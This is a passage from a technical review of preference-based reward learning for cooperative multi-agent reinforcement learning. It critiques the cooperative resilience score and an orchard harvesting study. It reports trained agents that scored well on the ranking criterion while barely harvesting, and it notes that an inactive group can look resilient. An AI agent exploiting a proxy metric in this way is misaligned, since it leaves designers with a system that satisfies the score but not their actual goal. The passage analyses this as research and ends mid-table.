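Bowling and colleagues found the exact conditions under which preferences correspond to a reward for the most recent event. In their setting, a judge compares lotteries, each of which is a set of possible histories with given probabilities. Four of the conditions are standard in expected utility theory. The judge must be able to compare any two lotteries, have no circular preferences, and ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when comparing them. If the judge ranks one lottery between two others, some mixture of those two must also be exactly as good as the middle one.

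The fifth condition is new and concerns time. Without discounting, it requires that if two histories each have a 50% chance and an extra event will come before one of them, the judge does not care which one.

A preference for taking turns violates this condition. Let the histories be $x$ and $y$ and the extra event be $x$. The condition then requires the judge to be indifferent between a lottery over $xx$ and $y$ and a lottery over $xy$ and $x$. But a judge who values sharing and favours neither agent prefers the lottery that contains $xy$. The general version of the condition allows the discount to depend on the event, but no choice of discounts satisfies it here, because sharing requires $y$ to be better than $x$ when agent 1 has just harvested and $x$ to be better than $y$ when agent 2 has.

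Designers can also give up state-based rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. One is the reward machine, which keeps a small memory, such as a record of who harvested last, and switches between reward functions as the memory changes. Another approach keeps a separate reward total for each agent and applies a function such as the minimum or product to the totals at the end.

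Several of these methods can each express a task that the others cannot. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no method both can express every task the others can and is straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They add that many existing reward-learning methods assume a reward for single transitions, so a designer who chooses a richer objective may also have to adapt the learning method.

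### Different rewards, same ranking

If some state-based reward does reproduce the ranking, it will not be the only one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which changes to a reward leave every comparison intact, even with unlimited data. The rewards it considers may depend on the transitions between states as well as on the states themselves.

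Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number leaves the order of the totals unchanged. So does changing the reward for moves that can never occur. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount. For example, a designer could add a bonus of 1 for entering the left half of the orchard and a charge of 1 for leaving it. If every run starts and ends in the right half and there is no discounting, the bonuses and charges cancel and every total stays the same.

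These changes do not affect which policies are best in the same environment. A larger problem is that even an error-free ranking contains only the order of the runs, while the best policy may depend on the size of the gaps between them. Apples grow back at random, so the result of any harvesting policy depends partly on chance. Suppose a cautious policy always leads to a middling run, while a bold one leads to a good run half the time and a collapse the other half.

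| Reward | Good run | Middling run | Collapse | Cautious policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | **0.9** | 0.5 |
| Version 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | **0.5** |

Both versions rank the three runs in the same order but favour different policies, so more comparisons of the same runs would not distinguish the two versions.

If a judge's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, their frequency supplies the missing information about how large the gaps between runs are. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of all possible runs would then determine the reward, except for potential shaping and the rewards for unreachable moves. They caution that this result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. A computed score doesn't make such mistakes, so the orchard study's second margin, which uses the difference between two scores, may be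 a more practical way to learn about the gaps. It works only if equal differences in the score mean equal differences in cooperative value.

Comparisons also do not determine when the reward arrives. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that their fitted rewards tended to come in spikes at a few steps, because only the total affects the fit. Spiky rewards give agents little guidance at the steps in between, so the researchers added a penalty for large changes in reward between neighbouring steps.

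Rewards that are interchangeable in one environment may not be in another. Skalse and colleagues show that when the reward may depend on the next state, some kinds of data leave it essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. Their strongest result does not apply to a reward of the form $r(s)$, but if a change in the orchard lets agents reach states they could never reach before, the old comparisons still contain no information about the reward in those states.

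### What the recordings must cover

So far we have assumed that the judge can compare every possible run. Real recordings cover only some runs, and it is not enough for a state to appear in them.

The hand fit in the orchard is an example. Runs A, B and C each began with one state in which all 16 apples were on the tree. Suppose the designer drops the single weight and gives each number of apples its own reward. The reward for 16 apples then appears once in every total, so it cancels out of every comparison. It could be a million or minus a million without changing the fit. Agents trained with the high value would never touch the tree, while agents trained with the low value would start eating at once. The original fit gave the full tree a definite reward only because the designer had assumed that reward rises linearly with the number of apples.

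The same thing can happen with a weighted sum of several features. If $X(A)$ is the list of feature totals for run $A$, the data affect the weights $w$ only through the differences

$$w\cdot\bigl(X(A)-X(B)\bigr).$$

Suppose that in every recorded pair, the run with more apples left is also the run in which the agents stand further from the tree, and the difference in distance is always proportional to the difference in apples. The designer can then shift weight in the reward from apples to distance without changing any comparison. Agents trained on a reward for distance would walk away from the tree, whatever happens to the apples. Experiments have produced misleading rewards of this kind from accurate rankings.

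For this reason, theoretical guarantees often require two kinds of coverage. When agents receive a reward at each step, it can be enough for the data to cover the transitions between states. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with corrupted comparisons, also requires the differences between compared runs to cover every direction in the feature space.

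### When the most likely reward is wrong

Poor coverage of pairs can distort the learned reward even when every behaviour appears in the data and every comparison is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state and three actions. In an orchard, these could be "share" (harvest but leave enough to regrow), "strip" (take everything) and "idle". The true reward is 1 for sharing and 0 for the other two.

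The data contain four behaviours. A good one always shares, two identical mediocre ones share with a small probability $\rho$ and otherwise strip, and a bad one always idles. The judge compares the bad behaviour with each of the other three and correctly ranks it lower each time, but never compares the good behaviour with the mediocre ones.

The fit uses the Bradley–Terry rule, with each behaviour's expected reward as its total. It also assumes that the three rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. If $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the rewards for sharing, stripping and idling, the loss is

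$$2\log\bigl(1+e^{-(\rho r_1+(1-\rho)r_2-r_3)}\bigr)+\log\bigl(1+e^{-(r_1-r_3)}\bigr).$$

Moving any reward from idling to stripping lowers both terms, so the best fit has $r_3=0$. We then only need to divide one unit of reward between sharing and stripping. The table uses $\rho=0.05$.

| Reward for share, strip, idle | Chance that mediocre beats bad | Chance that good beats bad | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
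| (0, 1, 0) | 72% | 50% | **1.35** |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 62% | 62% | 1.42 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 51% | 73% | 1.65 |

The fit improves on two comparisons when stripping gets more reward, but on only one when sharing does. For small enough $\rho$, the loss rises steadily as reward moves from stripping to sharing, so the unique best fit is (0, 1, 0). The good behaviour then earns 0 where the best available earns 1, the largest possible gap. Repeating the comparisons in the same proportions multiplies the loss by a constant, so it does not change the best fit.

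The example's result depends on several assumptions. With only one mediocre behaviour, the best fit gives sharing about 0.59 and stripping about 0.41, which puts them in the right order. Adding a single comparison in which good beats mediocre to the original data gives sharing about 0.94 and stripping about 0.06. If the total reward were not limited and each reward could be anything from 0 to 1, the best fit would be (1, 1, 0), and sharing would at least tie for first place.

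The result proves that the failure can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. The practical lesson for designers is to compare good runs with mediocre ones, because even many comparisons with terrible runs may reveal little about what makes a run good.

Kim and colleagues propose a method that avoids the failure but needs more information, namely an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. The method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its limit. In the example, the limit for the good behaviour is zero, so the input already specifies that sharing is optimal.

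Their experiments do suggest that coverage can make up for poor demonstrations. In a grid world with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the truly best policy's shortfall under the learned reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard likelihood method that learns from the demonstrations without ranking them barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

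### Several agents and one-agent deviations

With several agents, a reward can rank joint behaviours correctly and still fail to make the best one a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

Suppose each of two harvesters can hold back or grab. The designer ranks the outcomes by total harvest and fits a shared reward of 2, 1 or 0. Each agent receives this shared reward plus its own apples, as in the hybrid version of the orchard study.

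| Joint behaviour | Apples for agents 1 and 2 | Shared learned reward | Hybrid reward for agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5, 5 | 2 | 7, 7 |
| Only agent 1 grabs | 8, 0 | 1 | 9, 1 |
| Only agent 2 grabs | 0, 8 | 1 | 1, 9 |
| Both grab | 2, 2 | 0 | 2, 2 |

The learned reward orders the outcomes correctly, but an agent can raise its hybrid reward from 7 to 9 by grabbing while the other holds back. The only equilibrium is for both to grab. If the designer multiplies the learned reward by 4, holding back together gives each agent 13 and grabbing alone gives 12, so holding back together becomes stable. The threshold is a factor of 3. The designer cannot work out the necessary factor from the ranking, because multiplying the learned reward by any positive number preserves every comparison.

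Using only the shared reward removes this temptation. The joint behaviour with the highest total is then an equilibrium, since no change can raise the total. But there may also be worse equilibria. If two agents earn 2 for moving together to a richer tree, 1 for both staying and 0 for splitting up, neither gains by moving alone, so they may both stay.

Mu and colleagues studied agents that train on the sum of their separately learned rewards. They proved that an equilibrium under this learned sum approaches an equilibrium under the true sum as the number of comparisons grows, provided the data cover all the situations relevant to each agent's role. The result does not guarantee that the agents reach the best equilibrium.

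That coverage condition is strict, and Zhang and colleagues studied how far a designer can relax it when agents learn only from existing recordings, with a separate judgment for each agent. They proved that recordings that cover the equilibrium are not enough for several agents, although recordings that cover the best policy are enough for a single agent, because a cautious algorithm can avoid behaviour missing from the recordings.

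Their proof uses two games in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

| | Game 1: $a_1$ | Game 1: $a_2$ | Game 2: $a_1$ | Game 2: $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The player who chooses the row wants a high number and the player who chooses the column wants a low one. The equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$ in game 1 and $(a_2,b_2)$ in game 2. Suppose the recordings contain only these two joint actions. Each is worth 0.5 in both games, so the data are the same and no algorithm can tell which game produced them. Whatever policies an algorithm chooses, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.5 in at least one of the games.

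The same gap can occur in the orchard if the recordings show only both agents holding back and both grabbing, since they then omit what a lone grabber earns. Holding back gives an agent 5 apples, so an agent that cares only about its own harvest will abandon cooperation if grabbing alone gives it 8, but not if it gives 4.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that it is enough for the data to cover the equilibrium and every way one agent could depart from it. With ten agents and five actions each, a single step has 9,765,625 joint actions, but covering one joint action and every change a single agent could make to it requires only 41. The proof assumes rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and its algorithm is too slow for practical use.

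They therefore tested the idea with a simpler method on four games, using simulated judges. In Overcooked, a two-player cooperative cooking game, they varied the mix of recordings but kept the total at 960. "One novice" means a less skilled agent plays with an expert.

| Share of recordings | Average score |
|---|---|
| All expert teams | 3 |
| Three quarters expert, one quarter random | 35 |
| Half expert, one quarter one novice, one quarter random | 222 |
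| Equal parts expert, one novice, all novice and random | 239 |

Replacing a third of the expert recordings with one-novice recordings raised the score from 35 to 222, although results varied widely between runs. This effect did not hold in every game. In a game about spreading out to cover landmarks, all four mixes did about equally well. In one where agents tell each other where to go, adding random recordings to the expert ones helped a lot, but one-novice recordings added nothing further. In a chasing game that needs precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

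Good coverage was not enough in Overcooked either. The method also penalises agents for actions that are rare in the recordings, and agents trained on the most varied mix without that penalty scored 0.

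## The resilience score as a ranking criterion

The orchard study ranked its 500 runs by a score that a program computed from a formula, so the ranking had no ranking noise. It could still have criterion error if the score orders runs differently than their cooperative value does.

The resilience score comes from an earlier paper, *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in response to disruptions that threaten its members' joint welfare. The members can be people, machines or a mixture. "Transforming" covers changes in how the group works after a disruption, including improvements.

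### The four stages of the score

The designer first chooses welfare indicators, such as the number of apples on the trees, and records each one over time in two runs. The disrupted run gives a performance curve $P(t)$, and the undisturbed run gives a reference curve $R(t)$.

The second stage compares the curves after each disruption. Let $t_i$ be the step at which the disruption begins, $t_f$ the step at which the indicator is lowest, and $t_r$ the end of the period, which is either the next disruption or the end of the run. The failure profile $F$ covers the fall and the recovery profile $G$ covers the rest:

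$$F=\frac{\int_{t_i}^{t_f}P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_i}^{t_f}R(t)\,dt},\qquad G=\frac{\int_{t_f}^{t_r}P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_f}^{t_r}R(t)\,dt}.$$

A profile of 1 means that the indicator matched the reference on average. The indicator's score for this disruption weights the two profiles by time and counts the steps before the disruption in full:

$$J=\frac{t_i+F\,(t_f-t_i)+G\,(t_r-t_f)}{t_r}.$$

If there are several disruptions, the third stage combines their scores in order, starting with the first two:

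$$J_{12}=\frac{J_1+J_2}{2}\,\bigl(1+J_2-J_1\bigr).$$

The second factor raises the score of groups that cope better with the later disruption and lowers the score of those that cope worse. The method keeps the result between 0 and 1, then combines it with the score for the third disruption in the same way. Finally, it takes the harmonic mean over the $K$ indicators, $K/\sum_k (1/J_k)$, so that a good result on one indicator cannot easily offset a bad result on another.

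### A worked score

Suppose a disruption hits at step 500 of 1,000 and an indicator reaches its lowest point at step 600. The failure profile is 0.5 and the recovery profile is 0.8. The score is then

$$J=\frac{500+0.5\times 100+0.8\times 400}{1000}=0.87.$$

If the indicator instead drops to zero at step 500 and stays there, both profiles are 0 and the score is still 0.5. If the same total loss happens at step 900, the score is 0.9. For a disruption at step 500, the formula counts the first 500 steps as perfect whatever the group did in them. Anticipation and preparation are part of the definition, but they therefore count only through their effects after the disruption.

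If every run is disrupted at the same step, this credit does not change the order of runs on a single indicator, but it does weaken the harmonic mean's penalty for the collapse of one indicator. Suppose that in one run the apples vanish at step 500 while three other indicators stay at their reference levels. The four scores are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 0.8. In a second run, all four indicators settle at 58% of the reference after step 500, which gives 0.79, so the run with no apples ranks higher. If the score counted only the steps after the disruption, the first run would get 0 and the second 0.58.

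The two later papers that use the score give a different formula for the profiles, $\int P(t)/R(t)\,dt$. This integral grows with the length of the period, so in the worked example the profiles would be 50 and 320 and the score would be 133.5. A run that matched its reference throughout would score 170.5, although both papers state that such a run scores 1. Presumably the formula should also divide by the length of the period. Even then, it would not always agree with the ratio of integrals. If the reference is 10 apples for half the period and 2 for the other half, and the disrupted run has 5 and then 2, the average ratio is 0.75 but the ratio of the totals is 0.58.

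### Recovery and average level

When the reference curve is flat, the lowest point drops out of the formula, and the score depends only on the indicator's average level after the disruption. In the worked example, that average is 74% of the reference. An indicator that climbs steadily from 48% to 100% after the disruption has the same average, as does one that falls steadily from 100% to 48%. Both score 0.87, although the first group has recovered and the second may be heading for collapse.

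A collapse is even harder to detect with indicators that accumulate over the run. One indicator in the orchard study is each agent's cumulative consumption, the number of apples it has eaten so far. Suppose an agent eats steadily in the undisturbed run, but eats nothing after step 500 in the disrupted run. Its total then stays flat while the reference doubles. The ratio of the two integrals is 2/3, so an agent that eats nothing for half the run scores 0.83 on this indicator.

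### A reference that need not be good

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues say that the reference is "not necessarily an ideal behavior", since they aim to compare a system with and without disruptions. This makes sense for measuring how much a group loses to disruptions, but it is a problem when the score is used to rank groups by how well they do.

Suppose one group harvests 10 apples per 100 steps until a disruption at step 500 cuts this to 6. Another harvests 4 per 100 steps throughout. If the indicator is the harvest rate and the reference is each group's own undisturbed rate, the first group scores 0.8 and the second scores 1. Yet over 1,000 steps the first group harvests 80 apples and the second harvests 40, and the first harvests faster throughout, even after the disruption.

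The same problem affects a measure called group resilience. Shraga, Azran and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL*, compare a group's total reward $U$ in its original environment $M$ with its total in altered versions $M'$. A group is $C_K$-resilient if it keeps at least the fraction $C_K$ of its original total in every version within a chosen distance $K$ of the original:

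$$U(M')\ \ge\ C_K\,U(M).$$

In their experiments, they replaced "every version" with an average over randomly altered versions. They tested several ways for agents to communicate, and all of them raised resilience in an apple-harvesting game. Under the largest alterations, groups without communication kept 25% of their original total, compared with 33% to 38% for groups that communicated.

The ranking of the communicating groups depends on whether we compare the fraction they kept or the amount. In one type of group, agents chose messages that would have reduced their own prediction errors, while agents in a second type chose messages that would have reduced the whole group's errors. Under medium alterations, the first type kept 52% of its original total of about 132, or roughly 68, and the second kept 48% of about 187, or roughly 90. The first type is slightly more resilient by the fraction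 kept, but the second collected about 30% more after the change. Results varied a lot over the eight repetitions, so neither difference is certain.

Shraga and colleagues warn that a group that does nothing could look highly resilient. They offer a version that divides each total by the best achievable total in the same environment, which helps show how much of the loss was avoidable. But this can't change which of two groups ranks higher, because it multiplies both groups' fractions by the same number. Reporting the original total next to the fraction, as they do in their results, is more useful here.

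Resilience can also be measured without the reference. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the total reward the agents collect in a new episode that starts in the disturbed state. In the last example, the first group would collect 30 apples in the remaining 500 steps and the second 20, so the score would rank them in the order most people would want. However, a high score may reflect general skill rather than an ability to cope with disruptions.

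Across 82,620 experiments with robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and power grids, Li and colleagues found that groups that did well in ordinary conditions also tended to recover well from mild disturbances. This link weakened as the disturbances became more severe, so a separate measure of resilience is most useful when disturbances are large. Because the agents shared a reward, however, these tasks contained no social dilemma.

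The reference problem affects the orchard study less than it would affect a comparison of different groups. All 500 runs came from agents moving at random, so they can share one reference, and a run with more apples after the disruption then gets a higher score on that indicator. The problem would return if a designer added runs from better agents and scored each run against its own agents' undisturbed behaviour.

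### Which indicators, and which way up

The choice of indicators determines what "joint welfare" means. The 2024 paper uses apples per agent, living trees per agent, equality of consumption so far, and a hunger index. The orchard study has only one tree, so it replaces the number of trees with each agent's cumulative consumption, which produces one curve per agent. If each curve counts separately in the harmonic mean, consumption supplies two of the five scores with two agents but ten of the thirteen with ten agents. Adding agents would then unintentionally change the balance between eating apples and preserving them.

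Every indicator must also increase with welfare. Hunger and inequality decrease with welfare, so their indices have to be reversed. If a designer forgot to reverse the hunger index and hunger doubled after step 500, the profile would be 2 and the score 1.5, as if the group had benefited.

The method of reversal matters too. Suppose the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount, rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If equality is measured as one minus the Gini index, it falls from 0.8 to 0.6, which gives a profile of 0.75. If it is measured as one divided by the Gini index, it falls from 5 to 2.5, which gives a profile of 0.5. Both methods rank equality levels in the same order, but the harmonic mean weights the resulting profiles differently.

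The designer must also know when the disruption began. In the worked example, placing the start at step 600 instead of step 500 would raise the score from 0.87 to 0.92, because the worst 100 steps would count as undisturbed. The designer chooses the starting step in a simulator, but outside a simulator a slow decline in regrowth may have no clear beginning.

### The reward for improvement

The rule for combining disruptions has a flaw that is easier to see after multiplying it out:

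$$J_{12}=\frac{J_1(1-J_1)+J_2(1+J_2)}{2}.$$

The first term is largest when $J_1=0.5$. Above that level, coping better with the first disruption lowers the combined score. A group that scores 0.9 on both disruptions gets 0.9 overall, while a group that scores 0.5 on the first and 0.9 on the second gets 0.98. The rule was intended to reward learning, but a group that merely had a bad start gets the same credit as one that learned.

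The orchard study's ranking avoided this flaw because each run had only one disruption. It does affect the evidence that the score works.

### The validation

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested the score in Commons Harvest with two kinds of agents. One used reinforcement learning, with a reward of one point for each apple eaten. The other used the language model GPT-4, which received text descriptions of its surroundings and had added modules for memory, planning and reflection.

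In nine scenarios, apples disappeared one, two or three times. Each apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of disappearing, but at least one was left on every tree. For the trained agents, a single loss came at step 250, two losses at steps 50 and 250, and three at steps 50, 250 and 400. In three further scenarios, two bots that harvested unsustainably joined the group for a short, medium or long period. The researchers averaged the curves over five episodes before calculating the scores.

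Scores generally fell as the losses became larger or more frequent, and they fell with every increase in the bots' stay. Some went the other way:

| Agents | Unexpected result |
|---|---|
| Trained | Three losses at 30% scored higher than two at 30% |
| Trained | Two losses at 50% scored higher than two at 30% |
| GPT-4 | Three losses at 50% scored higher than two at 50% |
| GPT-4 | Two losses at 50% and two at 70% scored the same |

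Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute the higher scores with three losses to transformation, in which a group tolerates later disruptions better after experiencing earlier ones. They suggest that a mixture of agent dynamics, environmental conditions and variation between scenarios explains the results that did not fall with severity. They also call the results preliminary.

Adaptation is possible for the GPT-4 agents, which had a memory, but less plausible for the trained agents. The paper describes their networks as feedforward, so they respond to the current observation and store nothing from earlier steps. Such an agent could react to an orchard with fewer apples, but unless training continued during the tests, it could not use the experience of a loss at step 50 when it acted at step 250.

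Noise could explain all four results. Apples disappear and regrow at random, and five episodes may be too few to average this out.

The scoring method could also have produced the pattern. Suppose a group's profiles are 0.8 after every loss, so that it copes equally well each time and learns nothing. If $t_i$ counts from the start of the run, as the formula suggests, later disruptions get more credit for undisturbed time, even though that time includes earlier disruptions. The combination rule then treats the rise as improvement. With the same dates as in the experiment, the score on one indicator would be:

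| Losses | Run ends at step 500 | Run ends at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Two | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Three | 0.96 | 0.85 |

More disruptions produce a higher score without any adaptation in the shorter run, but not in the longer one. More severe disruptions could also raise the score. For example, if a heavier first loss lowers $J_1$ from 0.8 to 0.6 while $J_2$ stays at 0.8, the combined score rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

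The existing scenarios allow a better test of adaptation. The loss at step 250 is the first in some scenarios and the second in others, so a designer could compare the profiles after that step without the combination rule. The orchard's condition would differ between the two cases, but a group that learned from an earlier loss should tend to do better when the loss at step 250 is its second.

More fundamentally, the study had no independent standard of cooperative value. It mainly checked whether scores fell as disruptions became worse. If a fall is taken to support the score and a rise is explained as adaptation, almost no result could count against the score. The validation also used curves averaged over five episodes, whereas the orchard study ranked single runs, which are more affected by chance.

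The agents' ranking also depended on the type of disruption. Trained agents generally scored higher when apples disappeared, but GPT-4 agents scored higher in all three bot scenarios. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues point out that after the bots left, the GPT-4 agents' apple curve moved back towards its reference, while the trained agents kept harvesting as before. This difference may reflect real social adaptation, but it may also be partly due to each kind of agent having its own reference.

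Resilience may well depend on the type of disruption. Li and colleagues found that resilience to one type of disturbance, such as faulty observations, was a poor predictor of resilience to another, such as faulty actions. A ranking based only on losses of apples may therefore be a poor guide to how a group would cope with an intruder.

### People and language models

References became a practical problem in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), which compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents. Every run included a bot that harvested unsustainably, and the nine scenarios again combined one to three losses of apples with three levels of severity. Both kinds of group played with and without communication. When communication was allowed, people sent short voice messages and GPT-4 agents sent text.

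The groups behaved differently even without disruptions, so scoring each against itself would have been unfair. The researchers instead built a shared reference. For each indicator, they averaged five episodes per group, took the median of that average curve over time, and then took the median of the four groups' values.

For the two groups in the harvest example, the shared reference would be 7, halfway between 10 and 4. The group that falls from 10 to 6 now scores 0.93 and the group that stays at 4 scores 0.79, which corrects the order. But the score no longer isolates the effect of the disruption, and it depends on which groups are in the study. Adding a third group with a steady harvest of 6 would lower the reference to 6. The first and third groups would then both score 1, although only the first lost anything. A single reference value also cannot track an indicator that normally changes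 during a run, so even an undisturbed group may score above or below 1.

People scored higher than GPT-4 agents, and their scores stayed fairly stable as the disruptions became worse. Communication helped people only slightly. The GPT-4 agents' scores fell sharply in the harder scenarios when they couldn't communicate. Communication raised the agents' scores, but the scores still dropped when losses were both frequent and severe. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models may do better.

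The separate indicators support part of this result. People left more apples and trees, while GPT-4 agents tended to use them all up. Equality and the rate at which agents obtained food were similar for both groups. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people avoided eating the last apples.

Equality fell slightly when groups could communicate, probably because the players kept the bot away from the apples. If so, a sensible defence of the orchard lowered the welfare indicator. The measurement was accurate, but perhaps the group should not want equality with an agent that destroys the resource.

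The researchers also ran a longer version with people only, because the GPT-4 groups had exhausted the apples before step 250. These runs lasted 1,000 steps, and apples regrew more slowly. Every group that could communicate scored above 0.79, even though apples fell to about a quarter of their initial number and trees to about 60%, so a high score does not mean that the apples and trees were preserved.

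Without communication, scores dropped noticeably only with three losses at the mildest severity, and they rose again in harsher scenarios. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues again suggest adaptation, which is more plausible here because people remember earlier games. But participants always played the scenarios from easiest to hardest, so they had more practice by the time they reached the harsher ones. Playing the scenarios in random order would show how much of the rise came from practice.

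## Experiments that train cooperative agents on ranked trajectories

The resilience score was originally a way to compare groups, but in the orchard study Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used it to train new groups. In the orchard, each agent can gain at the other's expense, whereas most other experiments of this kind use tasks in which all agents share a goal.

### Fitting 27 rewards

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues fitted each of their three forms of reward (hand-made features, raw state variables and a neural network) to the 500 ranked runs of random behaviour. In these runs, the loss of apples at step 500 always left at least one apple. They drew the pairs of runs for each fit at random, from neighbours in the ranking, or by a mixture of the two. This gave three variants of the Bradley–Terry rule and six of the margin rule, which had two possible margins, for a total of 27 configurations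 across the three forms of reward.

The choice of margin and pairs changes how far apart the fitted rewards must be. Suppose the 500 scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so that neighbours differ by about 0.001. With a fixed margin of 1, each run's fitted reward must exceed the next one down by at least 1, so the best and worst runs must differ by at least 499. If the margin is instead the difference in scores, the best and worst runs only have to differ by 0.5. The fixed margin therefore requires the same minimum gap for a negligible difference in score as for a large one.

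The agents trained on the fitted rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Training lasted 500 runs of 1,000 steps. In one version the agents received only the shared learned reward, and in the hybrid version each agent was also rewarded for the apples it ate.

### Resilient agents that hardly ate

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues first tested the trained agents under the same kind of disruption as in the recordings. Agents trained with several of the rewards fitted by the Bradley–Terry rule scored high on resilience, but they preserved the apples mostly by being so cautious that they harvested few.

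This is the study's most important warning. The agents scored well on the criterion used to rank the runs, so the fault was criterion error rather than poor fit. More comparisons based on the same score would not have exposed it.

The reference curve may explain how such agents can score well. If the score compares a pair with its own undisturbed behaviour, the harvest of a pair that hardly eats can't fall far, as with the earlier group whose harvest was low but steady. Missing apples also soon grow back when nobody is stripping the tree.

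The random recordings may have contributed too. A random agent never decides to leave an apple for later, so when the apples last longer in a run, the agents often eat more overall as well. A ranking of such runs can't show whether apples on the tree are good in themselves or because someone will eat them. This matters once trained agents learn to guard a full tree without eating from it.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues dealt with the problem by choosing the winning reward on four criteria: high resilience, high total reward, few runs in which the agents ate the last apple, and little variation between runs. They chose a hybrid reward with hand-made features, fitted by the margin rule.

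This repair was sensible, but it means the result was not due to the ranking alone. The resilience score produced the candidates, and researchers chose among them by also looking at the harvest. A designer using only the score could have chosen one of the overcautious pairs.

### Why the hand-made features won

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute the feature-based reward's win partly to knowledge built into its features. A designer who includes features such as the supply of apples or the distance between agents has already decided what might matter, which leaves only a few weights to fit. The other two forms had to learn what mattered from the full state. The researchers consider them short of data rather than fundamentally flawed. The ranking yields many pairs, but these reuse the same 500 runs, so they contain much less independent information than the same number of unrelated pairs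 would.

For the weighted sum of raw variables, there may be a problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose the state lists each agent's position separately and the designer wants the agents to keep apart. The reward then has one part that depends on agent 1's position, $f$, and another that depends on agent 2's, $g$. For any two distant places $L$ and $R$,

$$[f(L)+g(R)]+[f(R)+g(L)]=[f(L)+g(L)]+[f(R)+g(R)].$$

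The left-hand side is the total reward for the two arrangements in which the agents are apart, and the right-hand side is the total for the two in which they are together. These totals are always equal, so no choice of weights can give both separated arrangements a higher reward than both crowded ones. A neural network could learn a reward that does, and a hand-made distance feature provides one directly.

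The winning reward encourages agents to stay where apples are plentiful and to keep away from each other. Consistent with this, one agent in later tests roamed widely while the other stayed along the right-hand edge and harvested with little movement. By contrast, PPO agents rewarded only for their own apples crowded into the same corner and competed.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues interpret this as a division of roles and describe the agents' behaviour as fair. But the harvest results combine what both agents ate, so they do not show whether the roaming agent and the stationary one ate similar amounts. Keeping apart helps the agents cooperate in this orchard, but the same reward weight would make them worse at a task such as carrying a heavy basket together.

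### Tests with three new disruptions

Testing agents only on the disruption used to develop their reward could make the method look better than it is. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues therefore designed longer runs of 5,000 steps with three disruptions. Apples vanished at step 1,250, regrowth slowed temporarily from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random from step 3,750 to step 3,900.

They compared the chosen hybrid agents with three baselines over 500 runs. One baseline moved at random, and another used PPO with a reward of one point per apple. The third used QMIX, which estimates the value of each agent's actions and combines the estimates into a team value.

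The hybrid agents ate the last apple in 66 of 500 runs (13.2%). They harvested significantly more than all three baselines, and their runs lasted significantly longer, usually for the full 5,000 steps. Their resilience was significantly higher than that of the random and PPO agents, but not that of the QMIX agents.

The comparison with QMIX raises another doubt about the score. The QMIX agents ate less than the hybrid agents and their runs ended sooner, yet 500 runs were not enough to show a clear difference in resilience. A real difference may still exist, but the hybrid agents' advantage showed up more reliably in simple counts of apples and steps than in the score.

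QMIX may also have been a weak baseline. When its agents earned one point per apple, they drifted towards parts of the grid without apples, so Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues raised the reward to ten points. Multiplying a reward by ten does not change which policy is best, so the problem was probably in the training. Even with the larger reward, the agents stayed clustered in one corner. The researchers acknowledge leaving out more recent methods for training cooperative agents.

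The hybrid reward was also tuned more than the baselines, since it was the best of 27 configurations and each baseline had only one or two versions. If 27 configurations were equally good and differed only by luck, the best would look about two standard deviations better than average. New test runs remove the luck of the first evaluation, but if they use the same agents, they don't remove luck in training, because a pair that happened to learn well keeps its advantage.

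### Four agents and three trees

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also ran a larger experiment, which is a better check on this kind of luck because they kept the chosen configuration but fitted a new reward and trained new agents. They fitted the reward to 400 ranked runs of random behaviour. Four agents shared three trees on a 16-by-16 grid. A tree disappeared for good once the agents had eaten all its apples, and regrowth stopped at 16 apples in total. They tested the agents in 50 runs of 2,000 steps, with a loss of apples at step 300.

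| Agents | Resilience score | Apples eaten | Length of run in steps | Runs in which agents ate the last apple |
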